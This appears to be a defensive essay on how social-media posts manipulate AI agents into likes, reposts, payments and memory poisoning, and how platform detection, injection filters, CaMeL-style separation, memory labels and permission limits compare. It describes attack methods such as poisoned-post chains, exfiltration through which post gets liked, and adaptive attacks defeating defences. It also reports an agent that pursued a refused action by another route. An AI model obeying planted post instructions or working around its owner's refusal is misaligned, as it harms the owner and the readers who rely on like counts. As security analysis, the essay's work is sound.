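False likes can change how people vote on a post. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site an upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote these comments than untreated ones, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. When the researchers added a false downvote instead, other users corrected it. A single early like from a manipulated agent could have a similar effect, although the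 size may differ on other platforms.

Later research suggests that visible engagement can also make people less careful. In a 2020 study by Mihai Avram and colleagues, people using a simulated news feed were more likely to share a questionable article and less likely to check it when it displayed higher engagement.

Neither study shows that a like changes what someone believes about a mine or an election. A person may upvote a comment because it already looks popular, then forget it. Real campaigns also compete with what people learn from friends, journalists and other sources.

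Research on the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign gives reason to doubt that such campaigns change many minds. Gregory Eady and colleagues reported in 2023 that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts. According to a summary by Schroeder and colleagues, the study found no detectable effects on opinions or turnout. They add that the campaign aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust as well, and that cost and speed limited its human operators.

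How much this finding applies to manipulated agents depends on why the campaign had so little effect. If it was mainly because the posts reached few people outside a small group, genuine accounts run by agents could make a campaign more effective, because they already have followers who trust them. If most people had firm political opinions that a few more posts couldn't change, agents would make little difference. Residents may have weaker opinions about an aquifer than about a presidential candidate, and so be easier to influence. No experiment cited here tests whether likes or reposts from manipulated agents change people's beliefs.

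### What defenders can use

Experience from fighting influence operations is most useful when an attacker uses several accounts. Investigators can compare which posts those accounts share, when they act and how they were set up. Orlando and colleagues compared the lists of posts that pairs of accounts had reposted, giving more weight to posts that few others shared. The operators' average overlap was 0.28 to 0.35, compared with 0.11 for ordinary users. Such comparisons can reveal coordination even when every account words its posts differently.

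Investigators can also trace a message back to its origin. Nimmo and Hutchins give a hypothetical example in which fake accounts share an unusual email provider and a type of computer-generated profile picture. A platform that recognises this combination can look for other accounts with it before they post. If such accounts had praised the false claim about the mine, the platform could connect them, even though the hydrologist's agent saw only what looked like strangers agreeing. The agent's owner could also provide the posts that were in the agent's context before it acted, a record that investigators rarely have for human audiences.

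The same methods can also lead investigators to the wrong accounts. Agents that run the same model on similar timers may repost the same article within minutes, even if their owners have never met. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots activity can be hard to distinguish from malicious coordination. A platform that suspended every account in such a group would punish the victims along with the attacker. Investigators may also fail to trace agents to their operator. Tran argues that weak identity checks on networks like Moltbook let an operator run many agents and deny owning them.

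Some attacks can succeed with one post from one account, which leaves no group to find. The theft from Grok's wallet didn't require a network of fake supporters or a change in anyone's opinion. Evidence that past campaigns changed few opinions should therefore give little reassurance to owners whose agents can make payments.

Most kill chains also leave out the agent's side of the attack. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) says existing frameworks mainly describe what operators do, and Nimmo and Hutchins say they optimised theirs for operations by people against people. An investigator using these frameworks would record the company's 20 accounts and its false claim about the mine. Whether that claim leads to a like, a saved note or a payment depends on the agent's model, memory and tools. The hydrologist can change these without knowing who wrote the post.

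## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Defences exist at four successive points: the platform, any filter in the agent's software, the model's training, and limits on the actions the model's output can trigger. Nearly all the published tests measure whether a defence stops a harmful action, such as sending an unauthorised email, so they provide little evidence about whether defences stop manipulated likes.

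### Detection by the platform

A platform can compare accounts and posts that an agent sees only one at a time. Searching for duplicate posts is the simplest comparison, but it achieves little. Moltbook suspended Zenity Labs' account for posting the same text twice, but the lab then generated varied posts and still drew visits from over 1,000 addresses. Comparing what accounts do is harder to evade. In the USC simulation, pairs of campaign accounts overlapped in their reposts about three times as much, on average, as pairs of ordinary accounts. But a platform can't work out from those averages how many innocent accounts it would suspend if it acted on repost overlap.

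The chain of posts in *The Like Trap* might be easier to detect than its harmless content suggests, because many of the posts resemble one another. Xing and colleagues' software writes 25 versions of each ordinary post it imitates, one for each of five changes at each of five stages, so the 200 poisoned posts come from about eight originals. The attack depends on this resemblance, because a like for one post helps the next only if the two are similar. A recommender system that already computes an embedding for every post could search for clusters of similar posts and show each reader only one post from each cluster.

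Nobody appears to have tested this defence, but one experiment suggests it would help. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of poisoned posts per stage from 5 to 40, the number that entered the last two stages through likes grew roughly in proportion. The drawback is that honest posts also form clusters, for example when twenty hydrologists share the same new paper.

### Weakening the effect of likes

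A platform can also give past likes less weight when it ranks posts. With a weight *w*, the score in the simulation becomes

similarity to the profile × (1 + *w* × mean similarity to recent likes).

Under the assumptions of the theorem described earlier, the lowest similarity to the profile that a chain of posts can reach is then

*c* / (1 + *w*(1 − *c*²)),

where *c* is the cut-off for clean posts. The table shows the result for a cut-off of 0.8.

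| Weight of past likes | Lowest similarity the chain can reach | Distance below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 1 (the standard setting) | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

The last stage in the earlier example had a similarity of 0.68, so it would be barely reachable with a weight of 0.5 and unreachable with a weight of 0.2. Xing and colleagues ran the simulation with weights of 0.2, 1 and 5, and the later stages took longer to appear at lower weights, but they did not test a low weight as a defence.

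A platform could reduce the weight of likes from agents but not from people. This too seems to be untested. The platform can recognise likes that arrive through its programming interface, but likes from an agent that operates a browser are harder to identify because it presses the same button as a person. The hydrologist's feed would also improve less from her agent's good choices.

Another untested defence is to put a broader mix of posts in each feed. The simulated platform draws each feed of ten from 100 candidates. If it drew from 1,000, the attacker's 200 posts could make up at most a fifth of the candidates, or two posts per feed on average. But 1,000 candidates would be almost half of the posts on this small platform, so the feed would become much less relevant, and many poisoned posts would become candidates without any likes. Reserving two or three places in each feed for posts chosen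 without regard to past likes would reduce relevance less but also give less protection.

Owners can act without the platform's help by telling their agents to prefer novelty. In the simulation, this instruction weakened the attack and mattered more than how many past likes the agent remembered. But an agent with that instruction might skip a good paper on an aquifer because it had just liked another aquifer paper. The OpenClaw test in *The Like Trap* showed that starting a new session for each visit doesn't solve the problem, because the platform stores the history of likes.

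### Filters on incoming text

After fetching posts, the agent's software can mark or inspect them before the model acts. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the owner's words. PromptShield is a classifier trained to detect injections. Another method uses a second language model to judge the text, and TaskTracker examines the first model's internal activity for signs that the text has changed that model's task.

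*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) lists approximate attack success rates for these methods. The rates come from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages.

| Defence | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o mini | 30–60% |
| Spotlighting | GPT-4o mini | 15% |
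| PromptShield | GPT-4o mini | 10% |
| Second model as judge | GPT-4o mini | 8% |
| TaskTracker | GPT-4o mini | 5% |
| All combined | GPT-4o mini | 2% |

These models are old, and the figures are too rough to rank the methods with confidence. The figures suggest that several filters together stop more attacks than any single filter.

OpenClaw adopted a kind of spotlighting early. According to the notes for a February 2026 release, OpenClaw treats browser and web content as untrusted by default and wraps it before passing it to the model. The project still warns owners that such content can carry hostile instructions even if only the owner can message the agent.

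Filters take computing time and remove some useful posts. An agent that reads ten posts every half hour reads 480 a day, so a filter that wrongly removed 1% of good posts would remove about five a day. Crude rules make more mistakes. Cheng and Tsao use a small checker that flags every email address, along with fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases, so it would flag a colleague's seminar announcement that included a contact email.

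Such a filter also would not catch the forum thread that recommended an insecure version of a program, because the thread contained no instruction. Zhang and colleagues point out that many existing defences check for malicious prompts or suspicious tool use, not for ordinary-looking claims backed by several accounts.

### Models that rank instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) describes one way to train a model to favour the developer and the user over text from tools. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, the training rewards the model for responding as it would have without the lower-ranked one. When the two are compatible, the model may follow both.

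This works best when the conflict is obvious. A post that asks for a like may not conflict with the hydrologist's instruction. In that case, the ranking gives no clear answer, and the model has to decide on other grounds whether the post deserves a like.

Better training probably contributed to the low injection rates of the newest models. Cheng and Tsao found that GPT-5 mini, with no added defences, resisted 97.2% of 22,899 attacks from the email challenge. They note that this matches the result of the combined filters on the older model. However, the attackers wrote these texts for other models and could not adjust them to GPT-5 mini, so the comparison favours the newer model.

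The cost of strict ranking is that the agent may also ignore colleagues' questions that the hydrologist wants it to answer.

Defences have generally performed worse against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero.

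### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Another approach accepts that a model may be fooled and limits what happens next. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, built a system called CaMeL that fixes the plan before any untrusted text arrives. It extends a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads. CaMeL works in five steps:

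1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that carries out the request.
2. An interpreter runs this program. The privileged model doesn't see the content that the tools return.
3. When the program needs information from a text, a "quarantined" model reads the text and returns a value in a specified format, such as a date or an address. This model has no tools.
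4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

Suppose a user asks the system to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and an attacker has edited the meeting notes. The notes can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads them. But the attacker could replace Bob's address in the notes, and the program would then send the document to the wrong person. The labels are meant to prevent this. They record that the address came from the notes, and a policy can forbid the interpreter from sending the document to anyone who doesn't already have permission to read it.

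The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work, some with planted attacks. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and needed nearly three times as many tokens for a typical task. Somebody also has to write the policies, and the system works poorly on requests whose steps depend on text it hasn't read yet, such as "do what Anna's email asks".

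### A reader and an actor in OpenClaw

Cheng and Tsao, of the security company Trend Micro, tested a simpler separation in OpenClaw. A reader agent sees the emails and can only store a summary. An actor agent can send email but sees only the summary. In the full version, the reader must write the summary in JSON, a structured format, with fields for the sender, subject, body summary and action items.

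Of the 22,899 attacks above, 649 succeeded against a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5 mini. The researchers ran these 649 against three defended versions of the agent.

| Version | Successful attacks out of 649 | Success rate | Attempts to steal budget figures that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no defence | 649 (by selection) | 100% | 173 of 173 |
| Single agent with JSON summary | 92 | 14.18% | 49 of 173 |
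| Reader and actor, no JSON | 2 | 0.31% | 0 of 173 |
| Reader and actor with JSON | 0 | 0% | 0 of 173 |

Separating the two agents helped far more than JSON alone, because with JSON alone the agent that read the attack could still send the email. The difference between two successes and none is too small to show whether adding JSON to the separation helps. Zero successes in 649 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%.

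In the full version, the checker flagged injected content in 63.7% of the summaries. The researchers had set it only to record such content, not block it, so the actor received these summaries and still did not send the emails. Cheng and Tsao conclude that the format lets content through but removes what makes it persuasive. They acknowledge that the defence would weaken if an attacker managed to put effective instructions into a field, and they did not test attacks designed to do this.

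The test may make the defence look better than it would be in use, for two reasons. First, an attack that works once doesn't always work again, so some of the 649 would probably have failed on a second run against the undefended agent, and the paper reports no such run. Second, the task was to process emails, with no legitimate need to send any, so an actor that never did anything would also have scored 0%. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the separation would prevent useful work.

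### What remains possible for an agent that likes posts

The hydrologist's agent is a hard case for both designs because it has to act on what it reads. Under CaMeL, her request might become a program that fetches ten posts, uses the quarantined model to check whether each is a good post about hydrology, and likes and reposts the ones that pass. A post could not trigger a payment, because the program contains no payment step and the model that reads the post has no tools. Her instruction never changes, so she could check the program once and use it for every run.

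But the model that answers "yes" has just read the post. A planted instruction, an invented popularity figure or a confident tone could still turn a no into a yes, and the program would then follow its plan and like the post. Debenedetti and colleagues state that CaMeL does not aim to defend against a closely related attack, in which text changes only other text, such as an email that causes a false summary, without affecting where data goes.

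CaMeL's strict mode wouldn't solve the problem. It treats everything inside a condition as dependent on the data in that condition, so every like would count as dependent on a stranger's post. If the policy forbade such actions, the agent couldn't like anything, and if it allowed them, the attacker could still compete for likes.

The same applies to a reader and an actor. The reader could score each post from one to five, and the actor could like every post that scores at least four. If the actor receives only post numbers and scores, the worst an attacker can do is change which posts get a like. Passing on scores would be safer than passing on a written summary, but the actor could no longer write a thoughtful reply, because it wouldn't know what the post was about. Nobody seems to have tested either design with likes or reposts.

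Separation is therefore worth having for an agent that can also make payments, install software or read private files. If a post tricks the agent into liking it, separation keeps that small mistake from leading to a larger one. For an agent that can only like posts, separation adds overhead and removes little of the risk.

### Keeping background reading out of memory

A false claim can also reach the owner later through the agent's memory. The most direct protection is to run each background visit in a separate session, so that the posts are no longer in the agent's context when the owner next asks a question. In the heartbeat experiment, agents that had saved no notes never gave the wrong advice in a new session. This is some evidence that the defence works, although Zhang and colleagues did not design the experiment to test it.

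George Zhang's *Heartbeat* (2026), the code change that added this option to OpenClaw on March 14, puts each run at between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, down from around 100,000. At 48 runs a day, that would reduce the daily total from 4.8 million tokens to at most 240,000. This defence therefore saves money, but it reduces continuity between sessions. If the hydrologist tells her agent at lunch that she is looking for papers on nitrate, a separate background session won't have this information unless the agent has saved it.

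Heartbeats still run in the agent's main session by default, and owners must change a setting to give them a separate one, according to OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat* (October 2026). However, the default prompt is now narrower. It tells the agent not to infer tasks from old conversations, and owners have to set up recurring checks, such as reading an inbox, as separate jobs. An owner who never asks for a feed to be read is thus less exposed than in January, but if she adds a feed to the heartbeat's notes and leaves the other settings alone, strangers' posts still enter the session where she chats.

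If a heartbeat run produces a meaningful result but the agent decides not to notify the owner, OpenClaw keeps a short record of the result as context for the next turn with the owner in that session. This helps the agent remember what it did, but it could also let a claim from a post reach the conversation without the owner having seen it.

### Labels, expiry and forgetting

A separate session doesn't protect long-term memory if the agent can still write to its memory file. Zhang and colleagues propose labelling sources, as mentioned earlier, showing owners more of what happens in the background, and adding checks before the agent uses notes from that file in sensitive tasks, but they tested none of these defences.

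OpenClaw has since built some of them. The version of April 29, 2026, added views that show where memories came from, according to changelogs-info (2026). OpenClaw's release notes list a test version from May that, by default, no longer gives memory and persona files to sub-agents, the helpers to which the main agent delegates work. A sub-agent that reads a feed would then start without the owner's private notes.

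By September, the software also used source labels to filter what entered long-term memory. A process called dreaming, according to OpenClaw, condenses past material into that memory. It discards material from untrusted sources before the model sees it, and automatic collection skips heartbeat sessions. Once a tool returns content from the network, everything the agent writes for the rest of that turn also counts as untrusted.

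These rules address the problem that the heartbeat experiment exposed, in which agents lose track of where a claim came from, but they don't cover the case it measured, in which the agent saved the claim at the user's request. OpenClaw acknowledges that its exclusions don't stop tools from writing to files directly. The label also applies only within a single turn, so if the agent repeats a claim the next morning without fetching anything, the software may treat the claim as the agent's own words. OpenClaw cites related research as context, not validation, and no published test appears to have repeated the heartbeat experiment on these later versions.

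Version 2.0, released on August 30, lets an agent recall relevant material from its owner's other private conversations, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*. Groups and channels are excluded, which keeps out one source of strangers' text. The wider recall makes memory more useful, but a false claim that the agent has already repeated in one private conversation might now surface in another.

The same version lets owners remove memories, but only those the software can trace to a source. If the hydrologist learned that a forum thread was false, she could delete what her agent derived from it without erasing its other memories. This wouldn't delete the original conversation or copies outside OpenClaw.

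Expiry would work even if she never discovered the error. The software could delete any note based on a feed after, say, three days, unless she confirmed it or the agent found the claim in a trusted source. In the earlier example, this rule would delete the false advice about version 6.1 before she asked about it a week later, but it would also delete a true warning about a security flaw. No experiment has measured how many false and useful claims such a rule would delete, and an attacker could get around it by posting the claim again every few days.

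## How much should such an agent be allowed to do alone?

None of these defences reliably stops a post from getting an undeserved like, so the hydrologist also has to decide what her agent may do without asking her. Her decision limits what a successful attack can achieve.

### Five levels of permission

The table sets out five levels for a feed-reading agent and what a poisoned post could gain at each.

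| Level | What the hydrologist's agent does | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise | Reads the feed and sends her a digest | A misleading summary, or a false claim that later turns up as advice |
| Draft for approval | Also lists posts worth liking and drafts replies, which she publishes herself | A place on the list, and her endorsement if she doesn't check it |
| Act with an approval step | Prepares each like or repost and waits for her permission | The same, for one careless click |
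| Act alone within limits | Likes up to ten posts a day but cannot pay or install anything | A few likes a day |
| Act alone without limits | Uses any of its tools as often as the model chooses | Anything the tools can do, as often as an attack works |

Even the first level carries some risk. If the agent can fetch web pages, a planted instruction could make it put information from the owner's files into a web address on the attacker's server and request that address. Willison pointed out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that loading an image or giving the owner a link to click can leak information in the same way.

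Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and carries out the task. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

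The hydrologist is an approver if the agent needs her approval to act, and close to an observer if it has no limits. If the agent only drafts, her role is between collaborator and consultant. Reading and summarising doesn't match any of these roles, because Feng and colleagues separate autonomy, which is how far the agent works without its user, from agency, which depends on its tools. Their example is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background. An agent that summarises a feed overnight is similar, because it can do little but works unsupervised. The table combines autonomy and agency because an attacker needs the agent to have a useful tool and to be able to use it without anyone stopping it.

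Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run with a given set of tools. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. Certification would suit a company's finished product better than an OpenClaw agent, whose owner can add a skill at any time.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

Some tools are fairly safe alone but dangerous in combination. Willison warns against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. An attacker can then plant an instruction in that content telling the agent to find the data and send it to him.

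The hydrologist's agent has all three if it can reply in public and reads the feed in its main session, where she also chats with it. Reading the feed in a separate session without access to her files and email would remove one of the three, the private data. Removing the reply tool would not fully prevent leaks, because in theory even a like can carry information. If an attacker publishes 16 posts and a planted instruction assigns a different answer to each, the post that the agent likes reveals which answer is true. That could leak a small fact about her, but copying a whole mailbox this way would be very slow.

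Willison's warning is about stolen data, but an agent with no private data to reveal can still be tricked into liking a post. He also distrusts filters, and considers catching 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security. The newest models stop more than 95% in their developers' tests, but an attacker can keep trying.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this warning and covers more kinds of harm. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, Meta advises, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in any one session:

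- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, the agent should not work alone. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

An agent that reads a public feed has property A, and if it likes posts it also has property C, because a like changes something on the platform. Whether it has B depends on whether the hydrologist's account counts as a sensitive system. Meta's example of an agent with only A and C is a research assistant whose browser starts without stored session data, which suggests that a logged-in account does count. If so, the hydrologist's agent needs supervision for every like, even in a separate session.

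She could satisfy the rule by removing any one of the properties, though each option has a drawback. She could remove A by restricting the agent to accounts she trusts, but it would miss new researchers, and a trusted account might still repost a stranger's text. She could remove B by having the agent like posts through a secondary account with no private messages. Those likes wouldn't carry her name, so they would be less useful to an attacker, but also to her colleagues. She could remove C by approving each like herself.

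Meta lists spam, the agent's mistakes and misinformation in its answers as problems that the rule doesn't solve, and notes that a user may confirm a warning without thinking. It also expects the rule to suit some background processes poorly, because asking a person during them is disruptive or ineffective. A heartbeat that reads a feed is one such process.

The rule can also miss a danger that two programs create together, as in the theft from Grok's wallet. A developer who checked Grok and Bankrbot separately might have found no violation, because Grok had no payment tool and Bankrbot ignored strangers' commands for that wallet.

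### The case for restriction

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people grow with the control that users hand over to agents. They collected statements about agents from company material, industry surveys and news articles, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values. They conclude that more autonomy brings more risk for several of these values, including privacy, safety and security.

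Several of their reasons apply to feed-reading agents. An agent with access to a bank account can empty it. Actions that seem safe one at a time can combine into something harmful. People are also more likely to trust a system's mistakes if it is usually right, and an agent that has picked good posts for months would earn that trust.

But their conclusion is narrower than the title might suggest, because by "fully autonomous" they mean an agent that can write and run its own code beyond the constraints people have set. An agent that can only read and like posts is far from this, while an OpenClaw agent that is allowed to run any command is much closer, even if its owner installed it only to like posts. Mitchell and colleagues favour semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, so a limit of ten likes a day fits their position.

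The paper offers arguments and examples rather than measurements. It gives good reason to think that handing over more control adds risk, but it can't show how much risk a particular permission adds. As a warning, it describes a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Those people had other evidence to check and a strong reason to look closely, both of which an owner lacks when she has to approve her agent's twentieth like of the day.

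### The case for more freedom

The main argument for letting the agent act alone is that the harm is often small, while preventing it takes a lot of the owner's time. A like is minor, and the owner can undo it. Suppose the hydrologist's agent reads 200 posts a day and selects 20 to like. Checking each one for ten seconds before approving it would take her about 20 hours a year, time she could have used to read the feed herself. Feng and colleagues also consider the approver role, in which the agent makes most decisions alone, ideal for tasks with many low-stakes decisions.

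Owners may also know about the risk and accept it. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Willison expects demand for such assistants to grow now that people have seen what an unrestricted one can do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that in 80 of them, the agent had acted under automatic approval. Some users choose this setting to avoid answering hundreds of approval prompts per session.

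Both points are persuasive for likes, but less so for an agent's other actions. The 80 reports describe cases that went wrong, so they also show what can happen to people who switch off approval altogether. An owner also has to know about a risk before she can accept it, and if the hydrologist never sees which posts persuaded her agent, she has little basis for judging how often it makes mistakes.

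### Do people read what they approve?

An approval step protects an owner only if she reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

The same article reports stronger evidence from an experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

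Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 937 (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers approved and missed only six that the testers caught. Using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make the automated check the default. The testers were not risking their own files, and people may read more carefully when they could lose something. The check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The experiment covered only coding, so it doesn't show whether such a check would detect that a post had manipulated an agent into liking it.

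Other research suggests that approval is weak evidence of attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners decide what to permit, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. In a preliminary study with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users' oversight of agents often lapsed without their noticing.

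People seem to review decisions more carefully when the decisions are fewer and larger. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflected preferences rather than safety concerns. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often. The hydrologist might therefore do better reviewing one list of proposed reposts each evening, with the full text of each post, than answering a prompt for every repost.

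She could also write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies reusable rules in plain language that settle later permission decisions or return them to the user. It cites Michael and Roesner, who reviewed 21 proposals and five commercial agents and found that current systems often make users choose between repeated approval and automated review that is hard to understand. They also found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. For example, a rule that allows reposts from everyone in the hydrologist's department is no longer safe if someone steals a colleague's account.

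An attacker can also exploit the approval step. Tran warns that a malicious post could lead an agent to ask its owner for a new "helpful" skill, which gives the attacker more to exploit once she agrees. Refusing a request may not stop the agent. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent continued with another approach. If the hydrologist refuses to let her agent repost a claim, the agent might make the same claim in a reply unless her refusal covers replies too.

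### What an unwanted action costs

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the type of action. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose the agent reads 200 posts a day, 1.48% of them are malicious (the share that 10a Labs found on Moltbook), and the agent complies with 5% of the malicious ones. The expected number of unwanted actions per day is

200 × 0.0148 × 0.05 = 0.148.

That is about one every seven days, or 54 a year. If the posts are independent, the chance of at least one in a given week is about 65%.

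The 5% is a guess, and the rate of unwanted actions is proportional to it. The agent would take one unwanted action about every 169 days at the 0.2% that Schneier quotes for single attacks on Claude Opus 5, and one every four days at the 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the public competition. The share of malicious posts is also uncertain. An ordinary feed on X may contain far fewer than Moltbook did, or many more if someone is targeting the hydrologist.

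The next table assumes a cost for each type of action and shows what 54 of them would cost her in a year.

| Unwanted action | Assumed cost of each | Cost per year | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | $0.10 | about $5 | Yes, but the platform may already have used it to rank posts |
| Repost | $5 | $270 | Partly, since followers may already have read it |
| Payment | $200 | $10,800 | Often not, especially with cryptocurrency |

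The payments probably cost less in reality, because models are likely to refuse a stranger's request for money more often than a request for a like. But even if unwanted payments were a hundred times rarer than unwanted likes, they would cost $108 a year, 20 times as much as the likes.

A daily limit on likes would hardly change the average, because the agent makes only about one mistake a week, but it would help on a day when an attacker finds wording that works and posts a hundred variations of it. A limit on the size of each payment reduces the cost of every mistake. If the agent can spend no more than $20 at a time, the yearly cost falls from $10,800 to $1,080. The owner would also need a daily limit on total spending, or an attacker could take a large sum through many small payments.

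An undo option helps most with likes. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action, not on who authorises it. Careful approval therefore doesn't make a payment easier to recover. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show users whether they could recover from the action, which would help them decide which requests to check closely.

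For reposts, a delay should work better than an undo option. If the agent holds each repost for 12 hours, the hydrologist can cancel a bad one before anyone reads it, and the others go out without any effort from her. But her reposts are always half a day late, and the delay doesn't help if she never looks at the waiting posts.

The benefit of approving payments depends on how carefully she reads the requests. If she caught only 13.6% of the bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did, about 47 of the 54 would go through and cost roughly $9,300. If she caught 90%, the cost would be $1,080. She is more likely to read carefully if her agent asks her once a week than if it asks 50 times a day, so asking her to approve likes too could make her payments less safe.

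On these assumptions, the agent could like posts on its own, up to a daily limit, hold reposts until she has had time to check them, and ask her before every payment or installation. It would be safer still to give an agent that reads a public feed no payment tool.

### When thousands of agents like the same post

This calculation includes only the owner's losses, but a like also affects other readers. Suppose 10,000 agents read the same poisoned post and 5% of them like it, giving it 500 likes. Under the Reddit formula described earlier, a post with 500 net upvotes ranks level with a post that has one upvote and appeared about 34 hours later. The attacker's post could therefore stay above newer, honest posts for more than a day, and it would look popular to people and other agents.

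Each of the 500 owners contributed one like and lost perhaps ten cents. No owner has much reason to change her settings, and if one did, the post would still have 499 likes. The hydrologist can accept a risk to her own reputation, but not on behalf of people who rely on the like count. The argument that users may choose their own level of risk is therefore weaker for engagement actions than it first appears, even though these actions harm the owner least.

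The platform is in a better position to act. It could give agents' likes less weight in its ranking, limit how many likes an agent may give, or show those likes separately from people's. Several platforms have gone further and banned automated likes.

### Who is responsible for what the agent does?

On X, the hydrologist's agent breaks the rules even if nobody manipulates it. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, prohibit all automated likes. Automated reposts may be acceptable if they serve entertainment, information or novelty, but not in bulk. Anyone who runs an AI reply bot needs prior written approval from X. The rules also prohibit automation that doesn't use the programming interface, such as scripting the website, which appears to rule out agents that operate a browser.

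X holds users responsible for what applications do with their accounts, and may suspend those accounts. Its rules contain no exception for cases where a stranger has manipulated a user's agent. Besides getting permission to access an account, an application's developer must clearly describe the automated actions, get the user's express consent to them and stop when the user asks.

These rules are strictest about the action that harms the owner least. X bans all automated likes but permits some automated reposts, which can embarrass the hydrologist in front of her followers. X doesn't give its reason, but the distinction makes more sense from the platform's point of view, since a repost is visible under her name while a like mainly adds to a total that many readers rely on.

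X has also restricted what programs can do. In February 2026, it limited automated replies on every plan except Enterprise and public-utility, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The software vendor OpenTweet claims that since April, a program can like posts or follow accounts only with Enterprise access, which costs about $42,000 a month. This restriction does not appear in X's automation rules. If the claim is correct, few personal agents can still like posts through the programming interface, and owners who ignore the rules will tend to use browser agents instead.

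Bluesky is similarly strict. Its *Developer Guidelines* define spam to include automated or bulk interactions that would notify a user, such as likes, follows and replies. Its *Community Guidelines* (2025) also prohibit artificially manipulating engagement figures, a rule that would apply to an attacker who tricks other people's agents. TikTok bans using bots to increase likes, according to Blotato, another software vendor.

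Reddit has long required people to decide their own votes, though a program may submit them. Moltbook, by contrast, instructs agents in its checklist to upvote posts they enjoy. The upvote from the hydrologist's agent would therefore be normal on Moltbook but would break Reddit's rules.

In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission issued a rule against selling or buying fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers or likes generated by bots. The rule applies when the seller or buyer knew or should have known that the indicators were fake, and the indicators misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. A company that paid someone to trick agents into liking its posts might violate this rule. The hydrologist would not, because she neither sells nor buys likes. A purely political campaign would probably fall outside the rule too. It is less clear whether a manipulated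 agent's like counts as fake under the rule, because software produced it, but from a real person's account and with that person's general permission.

A California law that took effect in January 2026, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Suppose a poisoned post leads the hydrologist's agent to write a reply that falsely accuses a colleague of fraud. If the colleague sued, the hydrologist couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. She could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the attacker was at fault, and a court might then consider how much freedom she had given the agent.
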